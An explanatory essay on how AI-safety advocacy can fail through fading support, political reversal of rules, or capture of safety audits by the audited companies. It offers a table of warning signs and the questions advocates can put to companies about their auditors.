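Advocates usually notice failure late, because their organisations go on holding meetings and issuing reports. *Movement Collapse Scenarios*, a 2019 post about effective altruism, describes several gradual declines that are hard to see from inside. In one, members drift away faster than new ones arrive. In another, leaders lose touch with everyone else. In a third, newcomers keep the movement's name but change what it means. Outsiders could check for signs of most of these declines.

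| Failure | Signs that it has begun | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | New members no longer replace those who leave; donations fall after a partial win; candidates stop mentioning AI | Turnout holds up in a year without a major incident |
| Reversal | Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place; enforcement budgets shrink; a company drops its support for limits after a rival overtakes it | A new administration keeps the rules it inherited |
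| Capture | The audited companies write the audit rules; auditors also sell them advice; every audit ends in approval | An audit delays a release, and the auditor keeps the contract |

No single sign proves much. Donations fall in recessions, and a run of clean audits could mean the companies had improved. A company might also have good reasons to help write the rules, since its engineers know the systems best. It would be more worrying if outsiders had no vote on the final text, or if nobody could read it.

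The first evidence on capture is due within weeks. By the end of January the six companies should have hired their auditors and adopted minimum standards for their safety controls. Advocates can then ask each company who wrote its standards, what its auditor may not examine, and whether the auditor can publish a finding that the company disputes.
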